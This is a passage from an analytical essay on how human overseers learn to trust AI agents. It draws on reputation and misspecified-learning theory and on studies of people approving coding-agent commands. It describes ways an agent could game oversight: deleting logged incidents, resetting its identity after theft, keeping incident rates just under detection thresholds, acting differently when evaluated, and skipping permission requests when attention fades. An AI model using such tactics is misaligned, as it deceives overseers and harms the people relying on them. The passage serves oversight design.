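
The mistake is also easy to undo. If one operator published a test result showing harm, the next would start from a 0.30 probability of harm and follow her own test. Operators who don't realise that others are copying are harder to correct. Dasaratha and He (2017) study people who treat every earlier choice as independent evidence. After seeing ten operators in a row choose to trust, such an operator would put the probability of harm at about 1 in 11,000, while a careful one would still put it at 0.16. In their model, mistakes become more likely when people can observe more of their predecessors.

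Cascades like this one depend on the tests being limited in strength. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, people's choices eventually match the truth, because someone always comes along with strong enough evidence to go against the crowd.

Showing each person fewer earlier choices doesn't solve the problem. In *On Learning with Finite Memory*, Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012) prove that when each person sees only the last K choices and has private evidence of limited strength, no set of decision rules guarantees that the choices settle on the truth. If K is at least 2, a designer can still make the chance of error shrink to zero by giving everyone an elaborate rule to follow. But people choosing for themselves won't adopt such rules, even if they care about the accuracy of everyone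 who comes after them.

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) finds that learning can succeed with limited evidence under certain random patterns of who sees whose choices. In the warehouse, a manager could hide the earlier choices from every tenth operator. Those operators would have to rely on their own tests, so anyone who knew who they were could learn from their decisions.

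### When the agent knows that overseers copy

The robot in the cascade doesn't respond to what the operators do. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* considers an agent that acts strategically. Each overseer sees the agent's last few actions and at least the previous overseer's choice. If commitment types are rare enough and the agent is patient enough, then in some equilibria the agent earns no more than it would if nobody ever trusted it.

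In these equilibria, the first overseer distrusts the agent and each later one almost always copies her predecessor. After a safe round, a distrustful overseer's successor switches to trust with a small probability s. Suppose that acting safely lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per round while overseers distrust it, and that their trust then raises its payoff by 1 per round forever. The agent is just willing to act safely if s = (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1 in 99 for γ = 0.99 and 1 in 999 for γ = 0.999. A more patient agent will wait longer, so overseers can be slower to trust it. Its losses during the wait then cancel the whole benefit of its reputation.

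Unlike the warehouse operators, these overseers never settle permanently on the wrong choice. They come to trust an agent that stays safe, but their learning can become arbitrarily slow as the agent becomes more patient. This result depends on overseers copying their predecessors. If each overseer saw only the agent's last action, and the agent gave up less by acting safely when she trusted it, a patient agent would get nearly the full benefit of a good reputation. Also seeing predecessors' choices can therefore make the outcome worse, although the theorem shows only that bad equilibria exist, not that overseers will end up in one.

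An earlier version of *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* proposes a remedy in which inspectors check a small share of the agent's current actions and certify the safe ones, so that some overseers see a certificate before they decide. This works if nobody can forge a certificate or get one for harmful conduct. Announcing only the harmful actions that inspectors find is ineffective, because when inspections are rare, the absence of a bad report is weak evidence of safety.

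### The mechanic with a short memory

When a mechanic does unneeded tune-ups to avoid looking bad, forgetting prevents the market from collapsing only by making the record useless, according to *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018).

In the earlier example, a motorist who expects honest repairs refuses to hire a mechanic only after he has replaced eight engines in a row, so she always hires him if she sees only the last seven visits. A good mechanic then has no reason to avoid replacing engines, so he always makes the right repair. But motorists also keep hiring a bad mechanic forever.

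If motorists see many more visits, the market collapses as before. Old visits eventually drop out of view, but motorists also see whether their predecessors hired the mechanic. Those who see a long run of replacements stay away, later ones see that nobody is hiring him and stay away too, and the original suspicion "echoes" indefinitely. Sperisen finds no intermediate memory length at which motorists learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to do unneeded repairs.

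Word of mouth may work better. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, considers motorists who hear about the latest visit with probability λ, the one before it with probability λ², and so on. If λ is below about 1/3, an average of fewer than 0.5 future customers hear about each visit. A good mechanic then ignores his reputation and repairs honestly, while some motorists still hear enough to avoid a bad one. If only 1% of mechanics were bad, the benefit would be tiny, because a motorist would need to hear about eight replacements before avoiding a mechanic. It could matter where bad mechanics are common.

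### Records the agent can edit

An agent that can delete log entries may not need to delete many. In the slow-evidence example, if a harmful agent removed half of its incidents from the log, incidents would make up 11% of the remaining entries. That is below the break-even rate of 14.5%, so an overseer who assumed the log was complete would eventually become certain that the agent was safe.

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies overseers who know that agents can delete actions from their records. Honest agents always act safely and never delete anything. An opportunistic agent loses less by deleting an action than by acting safely. Overseers see the entries that remain but not how many are missing.

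If everyone knows that the agent is opportunistic, it never acts safely in any equilibrium, because it can do harm and delete the entry to keep its current standing. If the agent might instead be honest, a long clean record is evidence of honesty, so a patient opportunistic agent sometimes acts safely to build one. It does so less often as its record grows.

Building a convincing record can take too long to be worthwhile. Suppose that 90% of agents are honest and that each agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving after each round. Only about 2% of honest agents then have records of 20 entries or fewer. If every opportunistic agent had a record that short, an overseer who met an agent with such a record would think it only 16% likely to be honest. Pei proves that as agents' expected lifespans grow, an opportunistic agent's average payoff in every equilibrium falls to almost what it would earn if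 nobody trusted it. This is true even if nearly all agents are honest. Honest agents with the same payoffs do no better, since an opportunistic agent could have imitated them.

Numbering the entries in order would solve much of the problem if the agent couldn't renumber them. A gap would then show that the agent had deleted something, which an honest agent never does.

### Agents that can start again

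An agent that can't edit its record may still be able to abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models markets in which a seller can cheaply replace its identity, such as markets for AI agents' services. A better and longer record brings an agent more business. In each round, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or it can take some of the money its customers have entrusted to it and then continue with a damaged reputation or under a new identity.

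For example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 per round, earns a 2% fee and could steal half of what it handles. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 20/0.01 = 2,000. If the agent steals, then earns nothing until it is back at full volume n rounds later, it gets 500 + 0.99ⁿ × 2,000. This is more than 2,000 if n is 28 or less. An agent that could rebuild its business that quickly would steal repeatedly, starting again each time.

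A better reputation doesn't always make an agent more careful, because more business increases both its future fees and the amount it can steal. Theft yields 0.5 per unit of volume, while future fees are worth 2 per unit with γ = 0.99 but only 0.4 with γ = 0.95. If the agent couldn't return after stealing, a fixed penalty of 50 would deter it with γ = 0.95 only when it handled less than 500 per round. Gatta and colleagues give general conditions under which temptation grows with reputation.

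They also show that forcing an agent to start from nothing deters theft more than letting it keep an established name with a bad mark, if the value of future business is otherwise the same, because the old name preserves part of its history. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals also helps, but it ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable. If the agent in the example could return to full volume in the next round, the deposit would have to exceed 480, nearly half of what the agent handles.

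A permanent identifier does not solve the problem by itself. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting public identifier that customers can attach feedback to. But the standard doesn't tie the identifier to a verified person or company, so whoever controls the agent may be able to abandon that identifier and create another. Overseers then have to judge the agent using their prior for newcomers. If agents with bad records are the most likely to change names, overseers should trust newcomers less than they otherwise would, which also hurts honest newcomers.

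### What a shared record needs

Overseers who take turns can learn as much as one who stays, even with little information about past rounds. If the agent's type is fixed and it repeats one action, the log-odds depend only on how often each outcome has occurred. In the slow-evidence example, an overseer needs only the number of rounds with an incident and the number without. A new overseer who reads these two totals will have the same belief as one who has watched every round, if they share a prior and agree on the incident rates. Tong's convergence result and the bound on the number of harmful rounds then apply to the whole succession of overseers.

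The totals have to cover every round since the agent's first, including those without incidents. An overseer who saw only a list of incidents, and doubled her odds that the agent is unsafe for each one, would want to stop a safe agent after its first accident. If the agent does several kinds of work with different risks, each kind needs its own totals.

The warehouse cascade shows that a record of decisions is a poor substitute for a record of outcomes. If overseers run tests, they should record every result, including those that didn't change their decisions. Otherwise, their successors may count the same evidence several times or never see it.

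The totals also have to stay with the agent when it changes its name, and the agent must not be able to alter them. Keeping records forever can do harm, however, when quality changes over time. *Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, models such a market and finds that unlimited records always cause trade to break down when sellers' average quality is low, while deleting records appropriately can sustain it. The best policy in this model keeps good reports for a short time and bad ones for longer, but not forever. Permanent totals suit an agent whose type never changes, as Tong's result assumes.

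## What if the overseer's picture of the agent is wrong?

An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion even from complete and permanent totals if she is wrong about what a safe agent's record looks like. In most of the examples so far, she has known each type's incident rate and only had to work out which type she was dealing with. If all her hypotheses are false, she has a *misspecified model*. More evidence will still make her more confident, but possibly in a false conclusion.

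### Settling on the closest hypothesis

Suppose an overseer thinks every agent is either safe, with incidents in 2% of rounds, or harmful, with incidents in 20%. A round without an incident is worth +10 to her, and a round with one is worth −400. The action is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = +1.8 per round if the agent is safe, and 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 400 = −72 if it is harmful. Her agent actually has incidents in 5% of rounds, so the action loses her an average of 10.5 per round.

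An incident multiplies her odds of harm by 10, and a quiet round multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Over a typical 100 rounds, five of them with incidents, her log-odds fall by about 7.8. If she started with a probability of harm of 1 in 1,000, she now puts it at about 1 in 2.4 million. She has also lost 1,050 over those rounds. As long as she keeps seeing outcomes, the probability she gives to harm tends to 0, and from some round on she always trusts the agent.

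Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed what beliefs converge to in such cases. For each hypothesis θ, let K(θ) be its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, calculated like η but with the true probabilities in place of the harmful type's and θ's in place of the safe type's. By the law of large numbers, the posterior weight of θ after n rounds is roughly proportional to its prior times exp(−n × K(θ)). The hypothesis with the smallest K loses weight most slowly, so after rescaling it ends up with nearly all the probability. Here K is 0.016 for the 2% hypothesis and 0.094 for the 20% hypothesis, so the overseer becomes certain of 2%. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove that belief in worse-fitting hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the gap in K. They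 also point out that Doob's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof uses the probabilities in the learner's prior and here the outcomes follow different ones.

The best-fitting hypothesis can lead the overseer to the wrong action because payoffs don't affect which hypothesis fits best. With these payoffs, the action loses money whenever the true incident rate is above 2.4%, but her belief moves towards "harmful" only if the rate is above 8.1%. She will end up trusting any agent whose rate is between the two. An agent with a rate of 8% would lose her almost 23 per round. The slow-evidence example happens to be much safer, because its action loses money when the rate is above 14.3% and her belief moves towards "harmful" when it is above 14.5%.

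She might still block a harmful agent by luck. If she can block the agent, she does so once the probability she assigns to harm passes 0.024. If she starts at 1 in 1,000, an early cluster of incidents takes her past that point between 12% and 29% of the time. The same haste that led her to block some safe agents would then protect her from a harmful one, although her reason for blocking it would be wrong.

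Sometimes beliefs never settle. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of someone who watches a fair coin but thinks it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Both hypotheses fit equally badly, so her log-odds wander without drift. She becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. An overseer would do the same if the agent's true incident rate were exactly 8.1%.

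### A simple check

The overseer could discover her mistake by counting incidents. Over 200 rounds, a safe agent should have about four (a 2% rate) and a harmful one about 40 (a 20% rate), but hers has about ten. A safe agent would have ten or more incidents with a probability below 1%, and a harmful one would almost never have so few. After 1,000 rounds, she would have seen about 50 incidents instead of the 20 or 200 she expected, a difference far too large to be luck.

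Bayes' rule only compares the overseer's hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't reveal the problem. She also has to check the most probable one against the agent's observed actions. Albrecht and colleagues automate this kind of check for a learner guessing another player's type. Their algorithm combines several statistical measures of how well a hypothesised type fits the observed actions, and learns during the interaction how much those measures would vary if the type were right. In their experiments, it was accurate and needed little computation.

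The warehouse operator would discover the error without running a check. In Tong's table, a harmful grab never produces a fast pick and a safe grab never topples a stack. Suppose that a good robot actually toppled one stack in 10,000 grabs. Its first fast pick would convince the operator that it was safe, and its first accident would then be impossible under the only hypothesis she had left. Her updated belief would be undefined, so she would have to reconsider her assumptions. No number of accidents would rule out a hypothesis that made them merely unlikely.

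### When her beliefs affect the evidence

The record may also depend on what the overseer does. Suppose the agent has incidents in 20% of rounds when nobody is watching and 10% when the overseer watches closely. She doesn't know that watching makes a difference, and thinks the rate is either always 10% or always 20%. She watches when she suspects the agent, to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

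While the overseer trusts the agent, she leaves it unwatched, sees many incidents and grows suspicious. She then starts watching, sees fewer incidents and becomes less suspicious. Her belief therefore stays near the point at which she switches, wherever that is. In the long run she leaves the agent unwatched in about 45% of rounds, which brings the overall incident rate to 14.5%, the rate at which her two hypotheses fit equally well. If she compared the rounds she watched with those she didn't, she would see that watching halves the incident rate.

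This outcome is an example of a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*), in which each player's strategy is the best one given her beliefs, and those beliefs put all their probability on the hypotheses that best fit the outcomes her strategy produces. Fit is measured only on the actions she takes, so her beliefs about untried actions can be very wrong. A Nash equilibrium instead requires her beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of players with misspecified models settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

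One example is based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then sees him perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But a poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one, because extreme results are unusual. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

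Her mistake then changes which performances she criticises. Suppose that her loss from criticising a good performance is twice the amount by which it was above average. If she knew that her comments had no effect, she would criticise only the below-average half of performances. In equilibrium she criticises about 81% of all performances, and the results continue to support her theory.

An overseer could make the same mistake with repairs. Suppose she recalibrates a robot after any week with two or more incidents. The robot makes five grabs a week, each with a 20% chance of an incident, and recalibration doesn't change that chance. The weeks that prompt a recalibration average 2.25 incidents, and the weeks that follow average 1. She sees incidents fall by more than half on average after a recalibration, so she may keep a harmful robot because she thinks recalibrating fixes it.

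Later work examines when behaviour settles. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that a learner's beliefs eventually follow whichever hypotheses best fit the mix of actions she has taken so far. They can therefore predict the long-run mix even when she never stops switching, as with the overseer who alternates between watching and trusting. Frick, Iijima and Ishii give general conditions in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* under which beliefs converge from some or all starting points.

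Making the overseer patient doesn't solve the problem. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) studies a learner who values the future and experiments when she thinks it worthwhile. However patient she is, if she settles on one action, it must be the best action for the current round given beliefs that fit her evidence. Some of these equilibria are stable, meaning that from suitable starting beliefs she will settle there with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In the three-rate example, trusting the agent is such an equilibrium, because a 2% rate best fits the outcomes of trusting it, and at that rate trusting is the better choice.

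None of these learners considers that all her hypotheses might be false, so none would think to check them by counting incidents. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats such learners as a special case of a broader theory, in which players can account for the possibility that their models are wrong when they choose what to do.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to AI systems in *Epistemic Traps*, but there the misspecified learner is the AI, not the overseer. For example, they model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as what happens when an AI can't distinguish approval from accuracy. Feedback that rewards agreement then confirms its mistaken view. The model predicts that sycophancy either persists or comes and goes in cycles, depending on the rewards. They report that experiments on six families of language models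 match these predictions. The model treats the people who give feedback as part of a fixed environment, so it can't show what happens when the overseer is also learning from false hypotheses.

### Would a richer prior help?

One remedy is for the overseer to consider more possibilities, which works well in the three-rate example. Suppose she allows for any incident rate between 0 and 100%, and starts as if she had already seen one incident in 100 rounds. Her estimate of the rate is then (1 + incidents)/(100 + rounds), and she stops the agent when it exceeds 2.4%. If the agent has an incident every 20 rounds, the third incident raises her estimate to 4/160, or 2.5%. She stops the agent after 60 rounds, having lost 630.

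A prior that covers more hypotheses can still leave out the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that when this happens, even in an infinite-dimensional model, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Adding hypotheses helps only if one of them is closer to the truth in ways that affect the overseer's decisions. The overseer who didn't realise that watching affects the agent could consider every constant incident rate and still alternate between watching and trusting, because no constant rate is right.

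An overseer that considers the true model possible may still fail to learn it, just as the firm never learned the true slope. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, firms that start with identical beliefs can become overconfident or underconfident purely because of the outcomes they happen to see.

A further difficulty arises when the agent also forms beliefs about the overseer. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the grain of truth assumption in Kalai and Lehrer's result can conflict with playing well. Albrecht and colleagues summarise his and related findings as showing that, in certain games under certain conditions, players can't both predict each other correctly and play optimally given their beliefs.

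A simple inspection game illustrates the difficulty. An overseer checks either the day shift or the night shift, and an agent cuts corners on one of them. The overseer wants to pick the same shift as the agent, which wants to avoid being checked. Suppose each considers every strategy for the other that a computer could carry out in one second. To find her best reply, the overseer has to calculate what all those strategies would do, which takes much longer than a second. The same is true for the agent, so neither considers the strategy the other actually uses. Raising the time limit lets both consider more strategies, but their best replies also take longer to calculate. Removing the limit doesn't help either, because no program can calculate the best reply to a mixture of all the strategies that programs can follow.

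The reflective oracles mentioned earlier can avoid this regress. If a program queried an oracle about what it was about to do, and then did the opposite, any definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some queries at random, with probabilities that make its answers consistent. If both players can use the same oracle, the best replies to all oracle-using strategies are also oracle-using strategies, so both players can include them on their lists.

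The 2025 work on limit-computable grains of truth describes a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the class. "Limit-computable" means that a program could keep revising its answer until it was right, though there might be no way to tell when that had happened. Such a program is little use to an overseer who has to decide before the next grab.

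A myopic overseer is unlikely to face this regress, because her rule only compares a probability with a threshold. An agent can easily predict that rule, but her hypotheses still need to include the agent's response to it. In the three-rate example, an agent that gained from incidents could keep its rate just below 8.1%, and the overseer would become certain that it was safe. This strategy is simpler than the imitation in the reputation games.

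### Situations she hasn't seen

Counting incidents can't reveal harm that occurs only in situations the overseer hasn't encountered, because η is then zero on everything she sees.

When the robots differed only on overloaded shelves, the operator's belief stayed at 0.30, but she could still learn. The first incident on an overloaded shelf would raise her belief to 0.72, because incident rates there are 60% for the harmful type and 10% for the safe one. But if only one grab in 10,000 involves an overloaded shelf, she may wait years for any evidence, and that evidence may be the accident she wanted to prevent.

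She does much worse if she doesn't realise that the shelf matters. Suppose she thinks that the incident rate is either 10% on every shelf or 60% on every shelf. She then counts ordinary grabs in the robot's favour, although both types perform equally well on them. After 20 typical ordinary grabs, she puts the probability that the robot is the harmful type at about 1 in 140,000. After 1,000, it would take more than 700 overloaded grabs in a row, on average, to make her suspicious, which makes her much harder to convince than someone who has never seen the robot.

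Tong assumes that situations arise independently of the agent's type. Managers could easily break this assumption by giving a robot they had doubts about only the easiest shelves. Its clean record would then partly reflect their caution, and a new operator who didn't know about that caution might trust the robot with heavier loads.

Records from tests may have a similar weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models often suspect they are being evaluated, and they may behave differently in ordinary use.

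### Agents that change

An update can make an agent's old record irrelevant, but an overseer who doesn't know about the update will still count it.

The better the agent's past record, the longer the overseer takes to notice that it has changed. In the slow-evidence example, suppose a safe agent has worked for 1,000 rounds when an update makes it harmful. The overseer's log-odds that the agent is harmful have fallen to about −37.5, and they now rise by only 0.044 per round. She therefore allows about 840 harmful rounds before she would stop it, losing roughly 33,600. If the harmful version had come to her as a new agent, with a prior of 0.30, she would have allowed between 13 and 28.

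She can limit the delay by modelling the possibility that the agent changes. If she assumes that a safe agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning harmful in any round, her probability of harm never falls below about 0.9%, however long the quiet spell. After a harmful update, she then allows at most about 115 harmful rounds on average. But a run of bad luck will occasionally make her suspect a safe agent again.

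A supplier that announced its updates could help her more. If she knew nothing else about the new version, she could go back to 0.30 at each update, as for a new agent. If she also knew what had changed, she could keep the part of the record that still applied. For example, the robot's record of steering around people might be as informative after a repair to its gripper as before.

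## Do real overseers learn from repetition?

Tong's overseer notices every outcome and updates her belief by exactly the right amount, but a person supervising an AI agent may do neither. Much of the recent evidence comes from software development, where people may approve an agent's commands dozens of times a day. It mostly measures whether they read what they approve. Evidence on how people learn from outcomes comes mainly from psychology experiments that don't involve AI.

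### One dangerous command

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for her approval. This resembles the oversight game with an agent that asks about nearly everything, so she can't infer from a request that the command is risky and has to judge the command itself.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

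Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point to the check's block rate.

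The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed the same.

Fading attention can undermine oversight even when the agent shares the overseer's goals. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that its operator minds the harm, but she notices a dangerous request only as often as these testers did. Early in a session, asking about a harmful grab saves 0.17 × 840 = 143 on average, more than the 100 lost by asking. After 50 requests, asking saves only 0.05 × 840 = 42, so the robot does better to go ahead without asking.

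These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the numbers while announcing that it was making the automated check the default for many customers. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more guarded. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions, and called the check "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so part of the testers' drop from 17% to 5% may reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become.

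Approving the dangerous command did nothing, which is the experiment's most important limitation for this question. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so no tester saw any damage, and each saw only one such command. The experiment is good evidence that attention fades, but without any bad outcomes, it couldn't show whether people learn from them.

A myopic overseer may even be right to skip the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A user who reads them all spends nearly three hours for each dangerous command she finds. Unless she expects the damage to be worse than losing three hours, she does better to approve prompts without reading them, and each harmless prompt gives her slightly more reason to.

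People did much better in a preregistered randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants who reviewed the agent's actions as they came up approved 40% of the overreaching ones. The rate was 46% in a second condition and 67% in a third, where participants had first written four rules for the agent. The 67% covers only the actions that the rules sent back for approval, so it doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

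Even the worst of these groups caught a larger share than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that bad actions came up more often. The participants reviewing actions as they came up each saw seven overreaching actions in a short session, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. But the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of bad action, so this explanation is a guess.

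### What people approve in ordinary use

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Little can be concluded from that rate alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is more informative because it shows that they are willing to say no.

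This fits how they divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users presumably care more about plans and find them easier to judge. But a user can reject a plan because she wants something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

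Commands can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Such a prompt looks the same whether the action is safe or harmful, so its information rate is close to zero even if the user reads it carefully.

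Many users have largely stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

### Stepping back with experience

People might hand over control because they have learned from outcomes that the agent is reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how Claude Code users change with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

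Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff give this view some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the staff were right to intervene less if the agent was getting better.

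On this reading, experienced users behave rather like Tong's passive learner, except that they can stop the agent without being asked. They watch what happens and act on it, which works for mistakes that show up quickly and that they can undo, but not for irreversible ones such as deleting a database.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the news site The Decoder wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's breakdown, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

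Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the program starts everyone on manual approval, so any change of settings tends to be towards less of it. The average user could also become more trusting without any individual changing her mind, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to stay for 750 sessions. Distinguishing better-aimed oversight from complacency would require knowing how many harmful actions users at each stage caught and missed. The August experiment measured something like this within a session and found a decline, but it didn't measure the effect of months of experience.

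*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, found somewhat fewer interruptions, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. But users either interrupted the agent or objected to what it had done in about half of all prompts. People who left all the coding to the agent also objected often, yet their code introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone. A vulnerability usually has no visible symptoms until someone exploits it, so a user can respond to everything she notices and still learn nothing about it.

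### Fewer comments, more approvals

Reviewers of AI-written code have more time to think than someone answering a permission prompt. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's history to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less approving.

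The change looks larger when reviews are grouped by the reviewer's experience at the time. From the least to the most experienced tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The submissions weren't getting shorter. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

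Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more often also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

That argument is weaker than it looks. A reviewer who approves code has less to comment on, so some of the connection between approval and fewer comments is automatic. Closer inspection also takes time, and it makes sense to spend less of it on an agent that has earned trust. The warehouse operator would be right to stop inspecting once good outcomes had made harm seem unlikely enough.

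People who reviewed more than one agent offer a better clue. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. If reviewers were learning about each agent from its record, the increases should differ unless the agents had improved about equally. They might have, since all of them received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality over time, so we can't tell whether reviewers were learning about the agents or just getting used to the job. They also caution that few people had reviewed two agents often enough for a proper comparison.

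Approval may not express a belief about the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system that treats approvals as signs of trust could then give the agent more freedom than anyone intended. Anthropic found a related mistake in its automated check. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because she had approved a similar action earlier. A careless approval can therefore make the check, which is meant to compensate for user carelessness, more likely to let a later dangerous action through.

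### After a bad experience

In the psychology experiments, people do see bad outcomes and respond to them strongly, typically making the mistake of avoiding too much afterwards. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes this as the "hot stove effect", a term from Denrell and March (2001). Someone who wrongly concludes that an option is bad avoids it and so never discovers the error, just as the overseer who blocks a safe agent never learns that it was safe.

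Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study a version in which people also generalise from the wrong feature. Participants repeatedly chose whether to approach or avoid items that varied in two features, and only one combination of those features was bad. People who saw outcomes only for the items they approached tended to pay attention to only one feature, while those who also saw what would have happened if they had approached the items they avoided paid attention to both. The false beliefs persisted despite long experience, and people kept forming them even when the researchers tried interventions that should have helped.

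*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) turned this into a game simple enough for preschoolers. It used 16 wooden blocks with spots or stripes, in black or white. Blocks with one combination, such as white stripes, brought a penalty. The rest, called "zaffs", set off a machine and earned a reward. A player who avoided a block lost nothing but didn't find out what it would have done.

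The first study tested 42 adults, whose pay depended partly on their performance. Typically, an adult in this trap meets a bad white-striped block and concludes that stripes are bad. She then avoids black-striped blocks as well, although they are zaffs. If the four kinds are equally common, she misses a third of the available rewards. She never discovers her mistake because she tries only spotted blocks, which all work.

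An operator could easily do the same with a robot that drops heavy loads only on the night shift. After one accident, she might ban it from carrying heavy loads at all and never discover that it handles them safely by day. Her rule would still prevent every accident of that kind. This is fairly encouraging if the main concern is harm, because people who see the damage do stop the actions that caused it, even if they also stop safe ones.

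Liquin and Gopnik's later studies help explain the mistake. Children aged four to seven explored more than adults and were more likely to learn the true rule. Both groups expected a loss from a block that resembled one that had already caused them a loss, but the children were more willing to try it anyway, so optimism doesn't explain why they explored more. When the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence the other usually collects, each group learned as the other usually does.

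The adults therefore reasoned well enough but lacked evidence. This supports requiring overseers to occasionally test agents they have blocked, when testing is safe. In the study, however, a block's features determined what it did, so one trial was enough to learn how that kind of block behaved. Incidents with a real agent depend partly on luck, and people may draw worse conclusions from noisy records than these adults did from consistent ones.

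Full feedback doesn't guarantee that people will coordinate, either. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four two-player games for at least 50 rounds each. They could see the payoff table, and after every round they learned the other player's move and both payoffs. They didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program. When two people played each other, their payoffs didn't consistently rise over the rounds, and they often failed to reach compromises that would have helped both.

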